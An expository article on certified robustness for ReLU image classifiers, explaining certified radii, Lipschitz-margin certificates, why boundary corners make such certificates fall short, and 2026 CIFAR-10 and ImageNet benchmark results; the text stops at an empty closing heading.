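# Limits of certified robustness in ReLU networks against an attacker who knows the whole network

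## What a certified radius promises and what a ReLU kink is

Certified robustness is a field of machine learning that seeks to prove, for a given classifier and input, that no change to the input smaller than a stated size can alter the classifier's answer. That size is the certified radius. Interest in such proofs goes back to *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), in which Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues showed that a deliberately computed change to a picture can make a deep image classifier misclassify it, even when a person can hardly see the change. The altered picture is called an adversarial example. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy stressed that these changes are deliberate worst cases. Brau, Piras and colleagues note in *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a tutorial on certifiable networks, that ordinary noise seldom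 produces an adversarial example unless the noise is large, although an attacker can find one with little computation.

Many defences followed. Their inventors showed that they stopped the known attacks, but stronger or merely better-tuned attacks later defeated a good number of them. A certificate prevents this for the changes it covers, because it is a proof about all of them, including those nobody has tried.

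Much of the theory concerns ReLU networks, which alternate two steps. They form weighted sums of their inputs, adding a constant to each, and then apply the function ReLU(z) = max(0, z) to every sum z. ReLU keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A sum together with its ReLU is called a unit. The unit is "on" when its sum is positive and "off" when it is negative.

### Margin, ball and radius

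A classifier of this kind computes a score for each class and returns the class with the highest score. The margin is the highest score minus the second-highest. With only two classes, the classifier needs just one number, the difference between the two scores, whose sign determines the class.

The L2, or Euclidean, size of a change from x to x′, written ‖x′ − x‖₂, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each coordinate. In an image whose pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing one value by 0.5 has an L2 size of 0.5, and so does changing 2,500 values by 0.01 each. The L2 ball of radius r around x contains every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖₂ < r.

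The true radius r* of an input is the distance from it to the nearest input that the classifier labels differently:

r*(x) = inf { ‖x′ − x‖₂ : class(x′) ≠ class(x) }.

*Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints* (Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues, 2016) defines the same quantity as pointwise robustness, but measures distance by the largest change in any one coordinate (the L∞ norm) instead of the Euclidean distance used in the formula above. *Provable Certificates for Adversarial Examples* (Jordan, Lewis and Dimakis) describes r*(x) as the radius of the largest ball around x on which the class stays the same. A certified radius is any number R that has been proved to satisfy R ≤ r*(x).

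In *SoK*, their survey of the field, Li, Xie and Li (2020) write such a proof as a search for a minimum. For a fixed radius r and a rival class, the search is for the smallest lead the original class has over that rival anywhere in the ball. If the smallest lead is above zero for every rival, the original class wins everywhere in the ball. The certifier need not find each minimum exactly, because any proven lower bound above zero is enough.

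Certifiers can go wrong in two directions, and each has its own term. Let cert(x, r) = 1 mean that the certifier vouches for radius r at input x, and 0 that it does not. A certifier is sound if

cert(x, r) = 1 implies class(x′) = class(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖₂ < r,

and complete if the implication also runs the other way, so that it certifies every claim of this form that is true. Soundness alone is cheap. A program that always returns 0 is sound, and useless. A program that always returns 1 is complete, and worse than useless. Leino (2023), in *Limitations of Piecewise Linearity for Efficient Robustness Certification*, accordingly requires soundness of any valid certifier and treats completeness as optional.

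If a complete certifier refuses to certify an input, an adversarial example exists within the radius. If an incomplete certifier refuses, there may be such an example, or the bound may only have been too loose. Papers use different error terms for completeness. *SoK* counts a certified robust input as a positive, so completeness rules out false negatives, while the survey *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) counts a violation as the positive, so completeness rules out false alarms. Some certifiers are sound only with a stated probability, such as 99.9 per cent. The chance comes from the certifier's random sampling and does not depend on the input.

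Nearly all certifiers that run on networks of useful size are incomplete, because complete verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete and the worst-case running time of the known methods grows exponentially with the number of units. Most certifiers therefore compute a radius that is quick to prove but usually smaller than r*.

### Two bounds on one number

An attack gives information of the opposite sort. Whoever exhibits an input at distance 2 with a different label has shown that r* is at most 2, and has shown nothing about whether a closer one exists. Singla and Feizi (2019) open *Robustness Certificates Against Adversarial Examples for ReLU Networks* with this asymmetry: researchers had been reporting the sizes of successful attacks as if they measured robustness, when a security guarantee needs a lower bound. Together the two bounds give the ordering that governs the whole subject:

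certified radius ≤ r* ≤ size of any attack found.

The ordering holds in any norm if the certifier is sound and all three quantities use the same norm. The gap between the smallest and largest quantities is the remaining uncertainty about r* for that input. When the two are equal, r* is known exactly.

On a small enough network one can compute the middle term, the true minimum, and see how far the attacks are from it. Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) did this in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*. They trained a network with three layers of 24 units on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and took ten test images. For each image and each of the nine wrong digits, they ran a strong gradient-based attack. Starting from its result, they used binary search with Reluplex, a sound and complete verifier, to find the smallest change that would produce that digit. In the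 38 of 90 searches that finished, the attack needed an average change of 0.042 in the L∞ norm, while the proven minimum averaged 0.038, so the attack came on average within about 12 per cent of the optimum. In many of these cases, though, the true minimum was 30 or 40 per cent smaller than the attack's result, because the attack had got stuck in a local minimum. The average leaves out the 52 searches that ran out of time, and the network is tiny, so the 12 per cent is no guide to large models. The experiment does show that even a good attack can greatly overstate robustness on a particular input.

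### What full knowledge gives the attacker

A white-box attacker knows the architecture, the weights and the defence. Most work on certification assumes this attacker, according to Li and colleagues. The assumption is prudent, since keeping the weights secret may not help for long. Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues (2024), in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*, recovered nearly a million parameters of an image classifier from only the labels it returned.

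Knowing the whole network does not, however, help an attacker defeat a sound certificate, because the certificate covers every x′ in the ball, no matter how the attacker finds it. The true radius r* does not depend on the attacker either, since it is a property of the network and the input. Of the three terms in the ordering, the attacker's knowledge affects only the last, the size of the attack. An attacker who has the weights can compute gradients, work out where the units switch, and use this to bring the size of the attack down towards r*.

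A sound certifier cannot certify a radius larger than r*. An attacker who finds an adversarial example whenever one exists has also solved the verifier's problem, so Li and colleagues equate the strongest possible attack with complete verification. If the certifier is unsound, it can certify a radius larger than r*, and an attacker could then find an adversarial example inside the certified ball.

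### A stable answer can be a wrong one

The definition of r* does not involve the correct label. If a classifier mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign and has a certified radius of 0.5 there, the proof guarantees that it will make the same mistake under every change smaller than 0.5. Brau and colleagues point out that certifying correctness would require knowing the correct label at the time of use, and that no current method comes close to this.

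The usual remedy is to evaluate on test inputs with known labels. Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test inputs that are both classified correctly and certified at r. It is a lower bound on the share that are correct and truly robust at that radius, because an incomplete certifier misses some robust inputs. It can be far below ordinary accuracy. For CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, Leino put the best certified accuracy under deterministic L2 certificates at about 60 per cent in 2023, when ordinary classifiers were well above 95 per cent.

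A certified radius can also be too large. A few faint strokes may turn a 3 into an 8, and a classifier that still labels the image 3 is then wrong because it is stable. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) made such changes within the range where certified models were provably constant, and human labellers assigned the altered images to a different class. The certificates were valid, but the assumption that every input in the ball deserves the same label was false, and no certifier checks that assumption.

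### Lipschitz at the kink, but not differentiable

The function ReLU(z) is flat to the left of zero and rises with slope 1 to the right, so its graph bends at zero. ReLU is not differentiable at this bend, but it is still Lipschitz there, so "non-Lipschitz corner" is the wrong name for it. The bend alone does not break a certificate. Because this distinction matters for certification, both properties need exact definitions.

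A function f is Lipschitz if some finite number L satisfies |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L‖x − y‖₂ for all x and y. The smallest such L is its Lipschitz constant. *Optimal estimates for the ℓᵖ-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks* (Dirksen, Finke and colleagues, 2025) writes this constant as the largest ratio of output change to input change over all pairs of points. A function is differentiable at a point if this ratio, measured from that point, approaches the same slope from either side as the input change shrinks to zero.

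ReLU is Lipschitz with constant 1. The ratio of the change in output to the change in input is 1 for two positive inputs and 0 for two negative inputs. If one input is negative and the other positive, the ratio lies between 0 and 1 because the output changes only over the positive part of the interval. The bound also holds when an input is exactly zero, although ReLU is not differentiable there because its slope is 1 on the right and 0 on the left.

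For comparison, the function √|z| is non-Lipschitz at zero. Between 0 and 0.0001 it rises by 0.01, a hundred times the input change, and the ratio grows without limit closer to zero. No ReLU network can behave like this. Its weighted sums and ReLUs are Lipschitz, and a chain of Lipschitz functions is Lipschitz, as Geuchen, Stöger and colleagues (2023) observe in *Upper and lower bounds for the Lipschitz constant of random neural networks*.

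The gradient, the list of slopes in each coordinate direction, is not Lipschitz at a kink. Between −h and h, the slope of ReLU jumps from 0 to 1 over a distance of 2h, and the ratio 1/(2h) exceeds any bound as h shrinks. *Why Smooth Stability Assumptions Fail for ReLU Learning* (2025) proves the corresponding fact for training, where the variables are the network's weights and the function is its error. With a single unit and a single training example, the gradient is exactly zero wherever the unit is off and stays close to a fixed non-zero value just across the switch, so no finite constant limits how fast the gradient varies. This matters for proofs about gradient descent that assume a smooth error function. A certificate, however, is a claim about labels, not about gradients. Labels depend on the values of the scores, which do not jump at a kink, so no kink can break a valid certificate.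 This includes the simplest certificate, which divides the margin by a Lipschitz constant.

A ReLU network's scores are continuous, but its label switches abruptly when one score overtakes another, as happens in every classifier that gives more than one answer. Szegedy and colleagues' 2013 description of the mappings deep networks learn as "fairly discontinuous" is therefore literally true of the label but not of the scores. For the same reason, a "Lipschitz classifier" is always a classifier whose scores are Lipschitz. Adversarial examples can also exist without kinks. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are vulnerable to them mainly because the networks are so linear. A purely linear classifier has no kinks, and there is an exact formula for the distance from an input to its decision boundary, but that distance can still be tiny.

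Kinks do make trouble for software that computes gradients. The usual chain-rule formula needs some value for ReLU's slope at zero, and a common choice is 0. Geuchen and colleagues give an example of what follows, the network

−ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2 − x1) + ReLU(2x1 − x2).

The first two terms add up to x2 − x1, so the output has no bend on the line x1 = x2, even though two units switch there, except at the origin, where the third unit switches too. On the positive half of that line, the formula returns the gradient (2, −1), whose length is √5 ≈ 2.24, but the network's steepest slope is √2 ≈ 1.41. On the negative half, it returns (0, 0), but the true gradient is (−1, 1). The points where a ReLU network has no gradient or the formula gives the wrong one have zero volume, and the Lipschitz constant equals the largest gradient length over the remaining points. The largest gradient length the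 formula returns over all points, kinks included, can therefore overestimate the constant but not underestimate it.

### Kinks and boundary corners

A ReLU unit passes its input through when it is on and outputs zero when it is off. For any fixed pattern of on and off units, the whole network is therefore one linear formula. The inputs that share a pattern form a linear region, and Singla and Feizi prove that each region is a convex polyhedron, however deep the network. Kinks are the boundaries between regions, where some unit's input sum is zero and the slope changes.

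The decision boundary is the set of inputs where the top two scores tie, which is different from the set of kinks. Within a region the boundary is flat, because the scores are linear there. It can turn only at a kink, where it crosses from one region into the next, and it usually does. A place where two flat pieces meet at an angle is a boundary corner. Carlini and colleagues, whose 2024 extraction work exploits this geometry, note that such points make up an infinitesimally small part of all kink points. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) explains that with d input coordinates, kinks and boundary pieces both have d − 1 dimensions, while their intersection has d − 2. In a plane, for example, kinks are lines and corners are single points. Most kink points lie deep inside the area assigned to one class, where the bend changes how fast the margin falls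 but not the label.

With three or more classes, the decision boundary can also have a corner where three scores tie, even if the classifier has no kinks. A two-class example avoids this.

### The running example

Take two input coordinates and one ReLU unit:

f(x) = x2 + ReLU(x1 − x2), with class 1 if f(x) > 0 and class 0 otherwise.

The coordinate x2 goes straight to the output. If x1 is larger than x2, the unit is on and f = x2 + (x1 − x2) = x1. If not, the unit is off and f = x2. So f(x) = max(x1, x2). Carlini and colleagues used this identity in 2017 to express maximum operations in a verifier that handled only ReLUs. The network has two linear regions, which meet at a kink along the diagonal x1 = x2. The gradient is (1, 0) below the diagonal and (0, 1) above it. Both gradients have length 1, so the Lipschitz constant of f is 1.

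Class 0 is the set of points where neither coordinate is positive, which is the lower-left quarter of the plane, including its edges. Those two edges form the decision boundary. One is the half-line where x1 = 0 and x2 ≤ 0, and the other is the half-line where x2 = 0 and x1 ≤ 0. They meet at a right angle at the origin, which is the boundary's only corner and the only point where the diagonal kink touches the boundary.

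The input is (0.8, 0.8), which lies on the kink, with f = 0.8 and class 1. Raising x1 by a small h raises f by h, while lowering x1 by h leaves f at 0.8, because x2 then sets the maximum. So f has no gradient at this input, but it is still Lipschitz there, because no step changes f by more than the step's length.

To reach class 0, both coordinates have to come down to zero or below, and each must therefore fall by at least 0.8. The L2 size of the change is at least √(0.8² + 0.8²), and the origin attains this value exactly:

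r* = 0.8√2 ≈ 1.131.

An attacker who tries (−0.2, −0.2) succeeds with a change of size 1.414. A white-box attacker, who can read the formula, moves the input to the origin and succeeds with a change of 1.131. No attacker can succeed with a smaller change, however much they know about the network. Below r*, certificates of 0.5 and 1.1 would both be valid at this input, and a user who received only the 0.5 certificate could not tell how far it fell short of r*.

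## Why Lipschitz certificates fall short near boundary corners

The simplest way to certify the input (0.8, 0.8) is to divide its score by a Lipschitz constant. The exact constant of 1 gives a radius of 0.8, while the true radius is 1.131. Software usually has to overestimate the constant, and the bound that standard rules give for this network reduces the certified radius to 0.331. The gap between 0.8 and 1.131 comes from the boundary corner at the origin, so a better estimate of the constant cannot close it.

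### From a margin to a radius

Take two classes and a single score f with Lipschitz constant L. A change δ in the input moves f by at most L‖δ‖₂. To switch the label, f has to reach zero, which is |f(x)| away, so no change smaller than

R = |f(x)| / L

can do it. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, use the certificate in this form. They treat a problem with more classes as a series of two-class problems, one per rival, and take the smallest radius.

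Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, proved a version that covers all classes at once. Let F(x) be the list of all the scores, and let L now be the Lipschitz constant of the whole list, so that ‖F(x + δ) − F(x)‖₂ ≤ L‖δ‖₂. Suppose the change lowers the winner's score by a and raises a rival's by b. These are two entries of the same list, so a² + b² ≤ L²‖δ‖₂². For a fixed sum of squares, a + b is largest when a and b are equal, and it is then √2 · L‖δ‖₂. The rival can overtake only if a + b is at least the margin, which gives

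R = margin / (√2 · L).

The factor of √2 covers the worst case, in which the top class's score falls exactly as fast as a competing class's score rises. A certifier can avoid this factor by bounding the difference between each pair of scores directly. If the last layer computes the score for class i as a weighted sum with weights wᵢ, the difference between the scores for classes i and j has a Lipschitz constant of at most ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖₂ times the Lipschitz constant of the preceding layers. Tsuzuku and colleagues used this pairwise bound in their experiments.

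Both formulas take little computation, because the constant is computed only once, after training, and each certificate then needs one ordinary evaluation of the network. Any upper bound on L can replace L, though the radius will be smaller, whereas an underestimate makes the certificate unsound. Without such a bound, a large margin guarantees little robustness. Brau and colleagues plot the margin of an ordinary 56-layer network around one CIFAR-10 image, where it falls from 10.2 to zero within a distance of about 0.07. For a network with a controlled constant, the certified radius at the same image is about 0.24.

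### How a loose constant shrinks the radius

For a ReLU network, the Lipschitz constant L is the length of the longest gradient in any linear region. A large network has too many regions to list, so software bounds the constant of each part separately and combines the bounds. The constant of a linear layer is the spectral norm of its weight matrix, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. The constant of ReLU is 1. The bounds are multiplied when one function feeds into another and added when the functions' outputs are added.

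In the running example, f(x) = x2 + ReLU(x1 − x2), the difference x1 − x2 has Lipschitz constant √2, because a step of length t along (1, −1) changes it by √2·t. Applying ReLU leaves the constant at √2. The term x2 has constant 1, so adding the two gives f the bound 1 + √2 ≈ 2.414. At (0.8, 0.8), where f = 0.8, the certified radius is 0.8/2.414 ≈ 0.331.

The addition rule's bound must hold even when both terms rise fastest in the same direction, but here they rise fastest in different directions. Where the unit is on, their gradients are (0, 1) and (1, −1), which partly cancel and sum to (1, 0), of length 1.

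The size of the overestimate depends on how the network represents the function. Many networks have no direct path from input to output, so x2 has to pass through units as ReLU(x2) − ReLU(−x2). This leaves the function and r* unchanged, but the first layer now has spectral norm 1.848 and the second 1.732. Their product is 3.20, which reduces the certified radius to 0.25.

The error compounds with depth. Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, trained small ReLU networks on artificial data with two input coordinates, where a grid search comes close to the true constant. From four layers to ten, the product of spectral norms rose from 33 to 19,248, while the grid search estimate rose from 6.6 to 17. On AlexNet, an early image classifier, the product was 36 million. Their improved bound, SeqLip, lowered this to about 5 million, but they did not determine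 how far that was above the true constant.

The product of the layers' norms equals the network's Lipschitz constant only if each layer's output points in the direction that the next layer stretches most. ReLU can do little to align those directions, because it can only set some coordinates of a vector to zero. In an idealised case, with random directions and layers that each stretch one direction far more than any other, each ReLU layer makes the product too large by a further factor of about π. In that case, a network with five linear layers and a ReLU between each pair has a product nearly 100 times the true constant.

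Computing the Lipschitz constant exactly is not a practical alternative for large networks. Scaman and Virmaux proved that finding the L2 constant is NP-hard even with a single hidden layer, so no polynomial-time method exists unless P = NP. In such a network, the gradient is the sum of the contributions from the units that are on, so the constant is the length of the longest sum that any on/off pattern can produce. They construct networks in which every pattern occurs for some input. Finding the constant then means finding which of the 2ⁿ subsets of n units has the longest sum, a maximisation problem already known to be NP-hard.

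Even approximating the Lipschitz constant is hard. Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*, showed this for the L1 and L∞ norms, up to a factor that grows almost linearly with the number of inputs. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) shows that for three-layer networks it is NP-hard to approximate the constant within any factor, for every Lp norm, including L2. The argument adds a ReLU to a network's output, so that the output is zero wherever the original score is not positive. The new network's Lipschitz constant is zero exactly when the original score is never positive. An estimate within any factor of the true constant would distinguish zero from non-zero, and so decide whether the score is positive anywhere, which is itself an NP-hard problem.

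These are worst cases, and the Lipschitz constants of small trained networks can be much easier to bound tightly. *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) poses the bound as a convex optimisation problem and reports values that almost equal the true constant on networks trained for MNIST. For standard pretrained networks, however, *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) still describes numerical bounds as vacuous.

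Tsuzuku and colleagues estimated how much each source of looseness shrinks the certified radius. On an ordinarily trained convolutional network, the layer-by-layer bound was about 40 times the largest gradient they could find anywhere. Replacing that global constant with the steepest slope near the input would have enlarged the radius by a further factor of only 1.13. Even then, the radius would have been 1.82 times smaller than the changes found by DeepFool, an attack that looks for the nearest input with a different label. The three factors multiply to about 80. The factor of 1.82 includes everything an exact local constant would still miss, including the effect of corners, but also any overshoot by the attack, so it is only a rough guide to the geometric loss.

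The factor of 40 was avoidable. Tsuzuku and colleagues trained a second network, adding √2 · c · L to the score of every wrong class during training so that the right class had to win by enough to certify a chosen radius c. The three factors fell to 1.42, 1.02 and 1.15, and the median certified radius rose from 0.012 to 1.02. That is larger than the median successful attack on the ordinary network, which had a size of 0.97.

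### Building the constant in

Later designs fix the constant in advance. If no layer can stretch a vector, the whole network has a constant of at most 1. Many designs use orthogonal weight matrices, which rotate or reflect vectors and so preserve their length.

Constraining every layer to norm 1 can shrink a ReLU network's margins. For example, a ReLU network can compute |x| as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which has Lipschitz constant 1, but its two layers each have norm √2, so the product of the norms is 2. Scaling both layers down to norm 1 makes the network compute |x|/2, which halves every margin. In general, a gradient passing back through a ReLU layer loses the coordinates of the units that are off, and layers with norm at most 1 cannot restore the lost length. The certificate still divides the margin by 1, although the score no longer changes that fast anywhere.

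The remedy is to use activations that preserve the gradient norm. MinMax takes its inputs in pairs and returns the larger and the smaller of each pair, and GroupSort extends this to larger groups by sorting them. Sorting only reorders the numbers, so the gradient keeps its norm as it passes back through the activation. LipNeXt uses a related activation, β-Abs, which takes the absolute value of a chosen share of the coordinates and leaves the rest unchanged. Hu and colleagues show that MinMax is the same as rotating each pair by 45 degrees, taking the absolute value of one coordinate and rotating back.

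MinMax is ideal for the running example, f(x) = max(x1, x2), because the network only has to sort its two inputs and return the larger. The layer norms multiply to exactly 1, which is the Lipschitz constant of f, so the certified radius at (0.8, 0.8) is 0.8.

### What an exact constant still misses

Four inputs with |f| = 0.8 show where the remaining loss occurs. They all get the same certificate because the score is the only property of an input that the formula uses.

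| Input | Class | Radius with L = 1 + √2 | Radius with L = 1 | r* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.8) | 1 | 0.331 | 0.8 | 1.131 |
| (0.8, 0.3) | 1 | 0.331 | 0.8 | 0.854 |
| (0.8, −0.5) | 1 | 0.331 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| (−0.8, −0.8) | 0 | 0.331 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

At (−0.8, −0.8) the certificate with the exact constant is tight, because an attacker needs to raise only one coordinate to zero, and f rises by the full length of that step. At (0.8, 0.8) the attacker has to lower both coordinates. The fastest way to lower f is to move straight towards the origin, which lowers it by only 1/√2 ≈ 0.707 per unit of distance. The certificate is too conservative here because its constant of 1 is the rate at which f rises when x1 or x2 alone increases, while the attacker has to make f fall.

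Whether the certificate falls short depends on which side of the corner the input is on. A kink near the input does not explain the shortfall, because both inputs lie on the kink x1 = x2 and the certificate falls short for only one of them. From inside class 0, the nearest boundary point always lies on a flat edge. From the upper-right quarter of the plane, where both coordinates are positive, the nearest boundary point is the corner. The certificate falls short everywhere in that quarter, and the shortfall is worst on the diagonal.

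A local Lipschitz constant does not help here. Any ball around (0.8, 0.8) contains points where f has slope 1, so the local constant is also 1.

The sharper the corner, the more the certificate can understate r*. For a corner in the plane whose narrower side has angle θ, and a score that falls off evenly from its two edges, r* exceeds the certificate by a factor of at most 1/sin(θ/2). This bound is 1.41 at 90 degrees and nearly 3.9 at 30 degrees, but only 1.04 at 150 degrees. The certificate may therefore lose little at each kink of a boundary that bends gently, even if there are thousands of kinks.

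### Flat level sets and round distances

Leino used the running example's boundary to develop a general argument. For a given radius ε, the inputs that are only just certified are those whose margin equals ε times the Lipschitz constant. They therefore form a level set, a set of inputs with equal margin, which in a piecewise-linear network consists of flat pieces. The inputs exactly ε from a corner form an arc. Flat pieces cannot coincide with an arc, so some robust inputs must go uncertified.

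For ε = 0.8, the level set in class 1 is a right angle with its corner at (0.8, 0.8). The inputs exactly 0.8 from the boundary follow the same two lines, but a quarter circle around the origin joins them. The square with opposite corners at the origin and (0.8, 0.8) gets no certificate at this radius. The quarter disc covers π/4, or 78.5 per cent, of this square, and the other 21.5 per cent is robust but uncertified.

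Leino extends the calculation to a corner where d flat faces meet at right angles. The uncertified square becomes a d-dimensional cube, and the share of it that really lies within ε of the corner is

π^(d/2) / (Γ(d/2 + 1) · 2^d),

where Γ is the function that extends factorials to fractions. This is 0.785 for d = 2, 0.524 for d = 3 and about 0.0025 for d = 10. In ten dimensions, then, about 399 of every 400 points in the cube are robust and still go uncertified. The point of the cube farthest from the corner is √d · ε away from the boundary, although its certificate is only ε. With ten faces that is a factor of 3.16.

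These figures come from a thought experiment and are shares of volume, whereas real images are not spread evenly through a cube. They also assume that many faces meet at right angles close to the data. Leino did not measure the corners of any trained image classifier, so how often such corners occur in one is unknown. The argument shows that the loss exists and can grow with dimension, but not that it is large in practice.

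Leino's formal theorem is broader than the example and uses a more lenient notion of completeness than the usual one. It requires only that, for each decision boundary a family of networks can represent, at least one network in the family has that boundary and gets exact certificates, since training might find that network. Certification by Lipschitz constant does not meet even this weaker requirement on piecewise-linear networks.

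An exact local Lipschitz constant also fails, because a piecewise-linear network has finitely many slopes and its local constant can change only in jumps. Two neighbouring inputs on either side of a jump can be equally far from the decision boundary and have almost the same margin, but the certifier divides one margin by a noticeably larger constant. At least one of the inputs then gets a radius that is too small.

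### Rounding the corner

The theorem rules out exact certificates for all inputs at once. It does not rule out getting close, and the running example shows how cheaply a network can do so in two dimensions. Replace the score by

g(x) = max(x1, x2, (x1 + x2)/√2).

The new term is positive only where x1 or x2 already is, so the decision boundary does not move. Each of the three terms has a gradient of length 1, so g has Lipschitz constant 1. At (0.8, 0.8), g is 1.131 and the certificate is exact. The new term cuts the corner off the right-angled level set. The certificate now falls short by at most a factor of 1.08, down from 1.41, and the worst case is halfway between two of the three gradient directions. With ten evenly spaced directions, the factor would be below 1.004.

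The certifier must also establish that the Lipschitz constant is 1. Multiplying the layers' constants gives √2, because the layer that computes the three terms can stretch a vector by that factor, and the certified radius is then 1.131/√2, or 0.8 again. Taking the largest constant of the three terms, which is valid for a maximum, keeps the gain. A network with well-shaped level sets can therefore get no benefit from them if its bound is loose.

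Leino tested whether training finds such shapes. He generated points of two classes on either side of the right-angled boundary, with the class 1 points curving around the corner and every point at least ε from the boundary. He then trained networks with one hidden layer of MinMax units to be certifiable at ε = 0.5. Two hidden units are enough to draw the ideal boundary, but not to certify every point. With 20 units, the trained network certified more points than the hand-built ideal could, but not all. With 200, it certified nearly all, and its level sets bent smoothly around the corner.

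Leino says this requires 100 times more units than the boundary itself does. That overstates the evidence, since only three sizes were tested and the threshold could lie anywhere between 20 and 200. The construction of g also shows that far fewer flat pieces would be enough in principle, so training is probably part of the reason for the extra units. High dimension is the more serious obstacle. The number of flat pieces has to grow exponentially with d to keep the loss at a d-sided corner within a few per cent, although a deep network can produce many pieces from few units.

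The smaller networks in the experiment tended to blunt the corner instead of leaving robust points uncertified. If image classifiers do the same, flat level sets will show up as lower ordinary accuracy rather than as a gap between certificates and attacks. Training rounds the level sets only where the training inputs require it, so a test image near some other corner may go uncertified even if the network classifies it robustly.

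### Is piecewise linearity the real obstacle?

Leino also proved that Lipschitz certificates are complete, in his sense, if the score may be any Lipschitz function. His proof uses a score that assigns the predicted class the distance from the input to the decision boundary and every other class zero. The difference between any two class scores then has Lipschitz constant 1. For two inputs with the same label, this follows from the triangle inequality. For two inputs with different labels, the line segment between them crosses the boundary, so their distances to the boundary add up to at most the segment's length. The certified radius therefore equals the distance to the boundary, r*.

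This describes an ideal score but not how to compute one. Certification was meant to avoid having to find the distance from an input to the boundary. Signed-distance classifiers are networks trained to approximate this distance, with a positive score on one side of the boundary and a negative score on the other. Brau and colleagues show that if the score is smooth and its gradient has length exactly 1 on an open region around the boundary, the score equals the signed distance near the boundary.

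The smoothness requirement in that condition matters. The score max(x1, x2) has a gradient of length 1 everywhere except on the kink, yet it is not the distance to its own boundary. MinMax and GroupSort preserve the gradient's length in the same way, so they fix the attenuation that ReLU causes but leave the level sets flat. A perfect score does not have to be smooth everywhere. In the running example, the true signed distance has a harmless kink along the diagonal inside class 0, but a perfect score does need a curved level set around the outside of the corner.

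A result from 2025 weakens the case against ReLU. Brau and colleagues report that Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb proved that residual ReLU networks with Lipschitz constant 1 can approximate any function with constant 1 arbitrarily closely on a bounded, closed set of inputs. Residual networks add each layer's input back to its output. The result covers networks with a single output score, which is enough for two classes. The signed distance has constant 1, so such a network can approximate it to within any η > 0, and its certificates then fall at most η short of the distance to the original boundary. An earlier theorem of the same kind covers GroupSort networks, but for the L∞ norm, and Brau and colleagues caution that it does not obviously carry over to L2.

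The density result is compatible with Leino's theorem because it guarantees approximation to within any tolerance, not exactness. It implies that the loss at corners depends on network size and training and is not an absolute limit. It does not establish how large a network must be for a given tolerance, and Leino's toy experiment suggests that the required size could be inconveniently large.

In 2023, Leino recommended designing smooth activation functions that also preserve the gradient's length. The LipNeXt experiments do not test this, because Hu and colleagues compared only MinMax and three settings of β-Abs, all of which are piecewise linear. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy at the smallest radius varied only between 72.5 and 73.2 per cent across them. LipNeXt does contain one curved operation. Just before the final scores, it replaces each feature map by its Euclidean length, so the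 network's level sets need not be flat. The paper's ablations do not vary this step, so any effect on the certificates is unknown. Randomized smoothing, which imposes a Lipschitz bound by adding noise to the input, naturally produces curved boundaries, and Leino suspects that this is part of its success.

### Certified accuracy in 2026

Benchmark results have improved mainly through better orthogonal layers, larger networks and more training data. The table gives CIFAR-10 results, in per cent, at the customary radii. They come from Hu and colleagues, who reprint the figures for BRONet, a 2025 network by Lai and colleagues. A radius of 36/255, or about 0.14, corresponds to changing one colour value of one pixel by 36 of its 255 steps.

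| Network | Parameters | Generated training images | Ordinary accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 72/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet | 68 million | no | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| LipNeXt | 64 million | no | 81.5 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | no | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| BRONet | 68 million | yes | 87.2 | 78.3 | 67.4 | 54.5 |
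| LipNeXt | 512 million | yes | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |

The best certified accuracy at 36/255 is about 20 points above the roughly 60 per cent that Leino reported in 2023. Model size alone explains little of this gain. Without generated training images, quadrupling LipNeXt's size raised ordinary accuracy and certified accuracy at the smallest radius, but lowered certified accuracy at the two larger radii. Hu and colleagues attribute such declines to overfitting on a small data set. This fits Leino's concern that certifiability may generalise worse than accuracy, but it isn't evidence that corners are the cause. With generated images, the largest LipNeXt has more than seven times as many parameters as BRONet, and beats it by 5.5 points in ordinary accuracy but only 1.3 points in certified accuracy at 108/255.

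On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, a LipNeXt with two billion parameters reaches 57.0 per cent ordinary accuracy and 41.2 per cent certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255. A second model, trained for a radius of 1, reaches 41.0 per cent ordinary accuracy and 22.4 per cent certified accuracy.

Hu and colleagues do not report accuracy under attack for these networks, so their results do not show how much of the shortfall is real vulnerability and how much is looseness in the certificate. Ordinary accuracy is the only upper bound they give. For the largest CIFAR-10 model, between 81.7 and 92.7 per cent of images are both correctly classified and truly robust at 36/255. At 108/255, the range is 55.8 to 92.7 per cent.

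Such a range can be wide even after an attack narrows it. In an older example, Tsuzuku and colleagues trained a 16-layer residual network on photographs of house numbers and certified a radius above 0.029 for just over half of the test images. Under a strong gradient-based L2 attack, 86.9 per cent of the images kept their correct label when changes were limited to size 0.2, and 55.1 per cent did at 0.5. The attack thus typically needed a change more than 17 times as large as the typical certified radius. They ran the attack for 100 steps without restarts, and a more thorough search would probably have narrowed the gap by finding smaller changes that worked.

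### A layer that really is non-Lipschitz

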